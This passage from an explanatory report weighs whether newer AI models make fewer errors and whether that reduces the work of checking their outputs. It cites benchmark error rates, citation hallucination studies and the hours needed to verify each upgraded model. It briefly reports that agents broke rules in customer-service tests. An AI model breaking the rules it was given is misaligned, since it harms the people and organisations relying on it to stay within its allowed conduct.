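The most convincing evidence that progress reduces errors comes from giving the same realistic task to old and new models. When Queen and Zou reused the 2023 prompts with newer models, invented references fell from more than half of all citations to very few. In the analysis of Google searches described in the first section, the share of wrong AI summaries fell from 15% with Gemini 2 to 9% with Gemini 3. Newer agents also broke fewer rules in the customer service tests by Rabanser and colleagues. The tasks did not get easier, so people doing the same work with a newer model would probably have received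 fewer wrong outputs.

Published research can also make current models look worse than they are. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the models were a median of 15.6 months old when the results appeared online. Of the publications from 2026, 69% tested models that were at least a year old. Queen and Zou report that most of the weaknesses they tested had disappeared or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication. The latest studies may therefore describe errors that the models now in use make much less often.

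This argument is strongest for individual errors on familiar tasks and weaker for the total number of errors, which also depends on how much people use AI. It doesn't show that anyone can safely stop checking.

### The case that checking has not

A model can make far fewer errors and still make too many to go unchecked. In the earlier cost example, the break-even error rate was 6.25%. On AA-Omniscience, about 42% of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's answers were wrong, compared with 29% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 26% for Claude Fable 5.1 and, on the new questions, 13% for Claude Fable 5.2. An organisation asking questions that hard would have had to check every answer from all four models. It would have found fewer errors with the more accurate models but saved no checking time.

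Better discrimination could reduce the checking load before the overall error rate falls that far, which is why its lack of progress on GAIA matters so much. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people around the world in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of verifying its outputs.

The argument doesn't apply equally to all work. On some routine tasks, the error rate will already have fallen below the break-even rate, and a better model removes the need for routine checks. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between agents that assist a person and agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant because someone reviews its work before it takes effect, but it would be unacceptable without that review. Benchmark gains can therefore make AI useful for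 more work without making it safe to use unreviewed.

Frequent upgrades add checking work, because the results of checking one model do not carry over to the next. An organisation that always used the top-scoring model on AA-Omniscience would have changed models at least three times between November 2025 and December 2026. As calculated earlier, showing that a model's error rate is below 0.125% takes about 2,400 checks without an error, or 240 hours. Doing this after each change would have taken at least 720 hours. If an error rate of 6.25% is acceptable, 47 checks without an error are enough, and three rounds would have taken about 14 hours.
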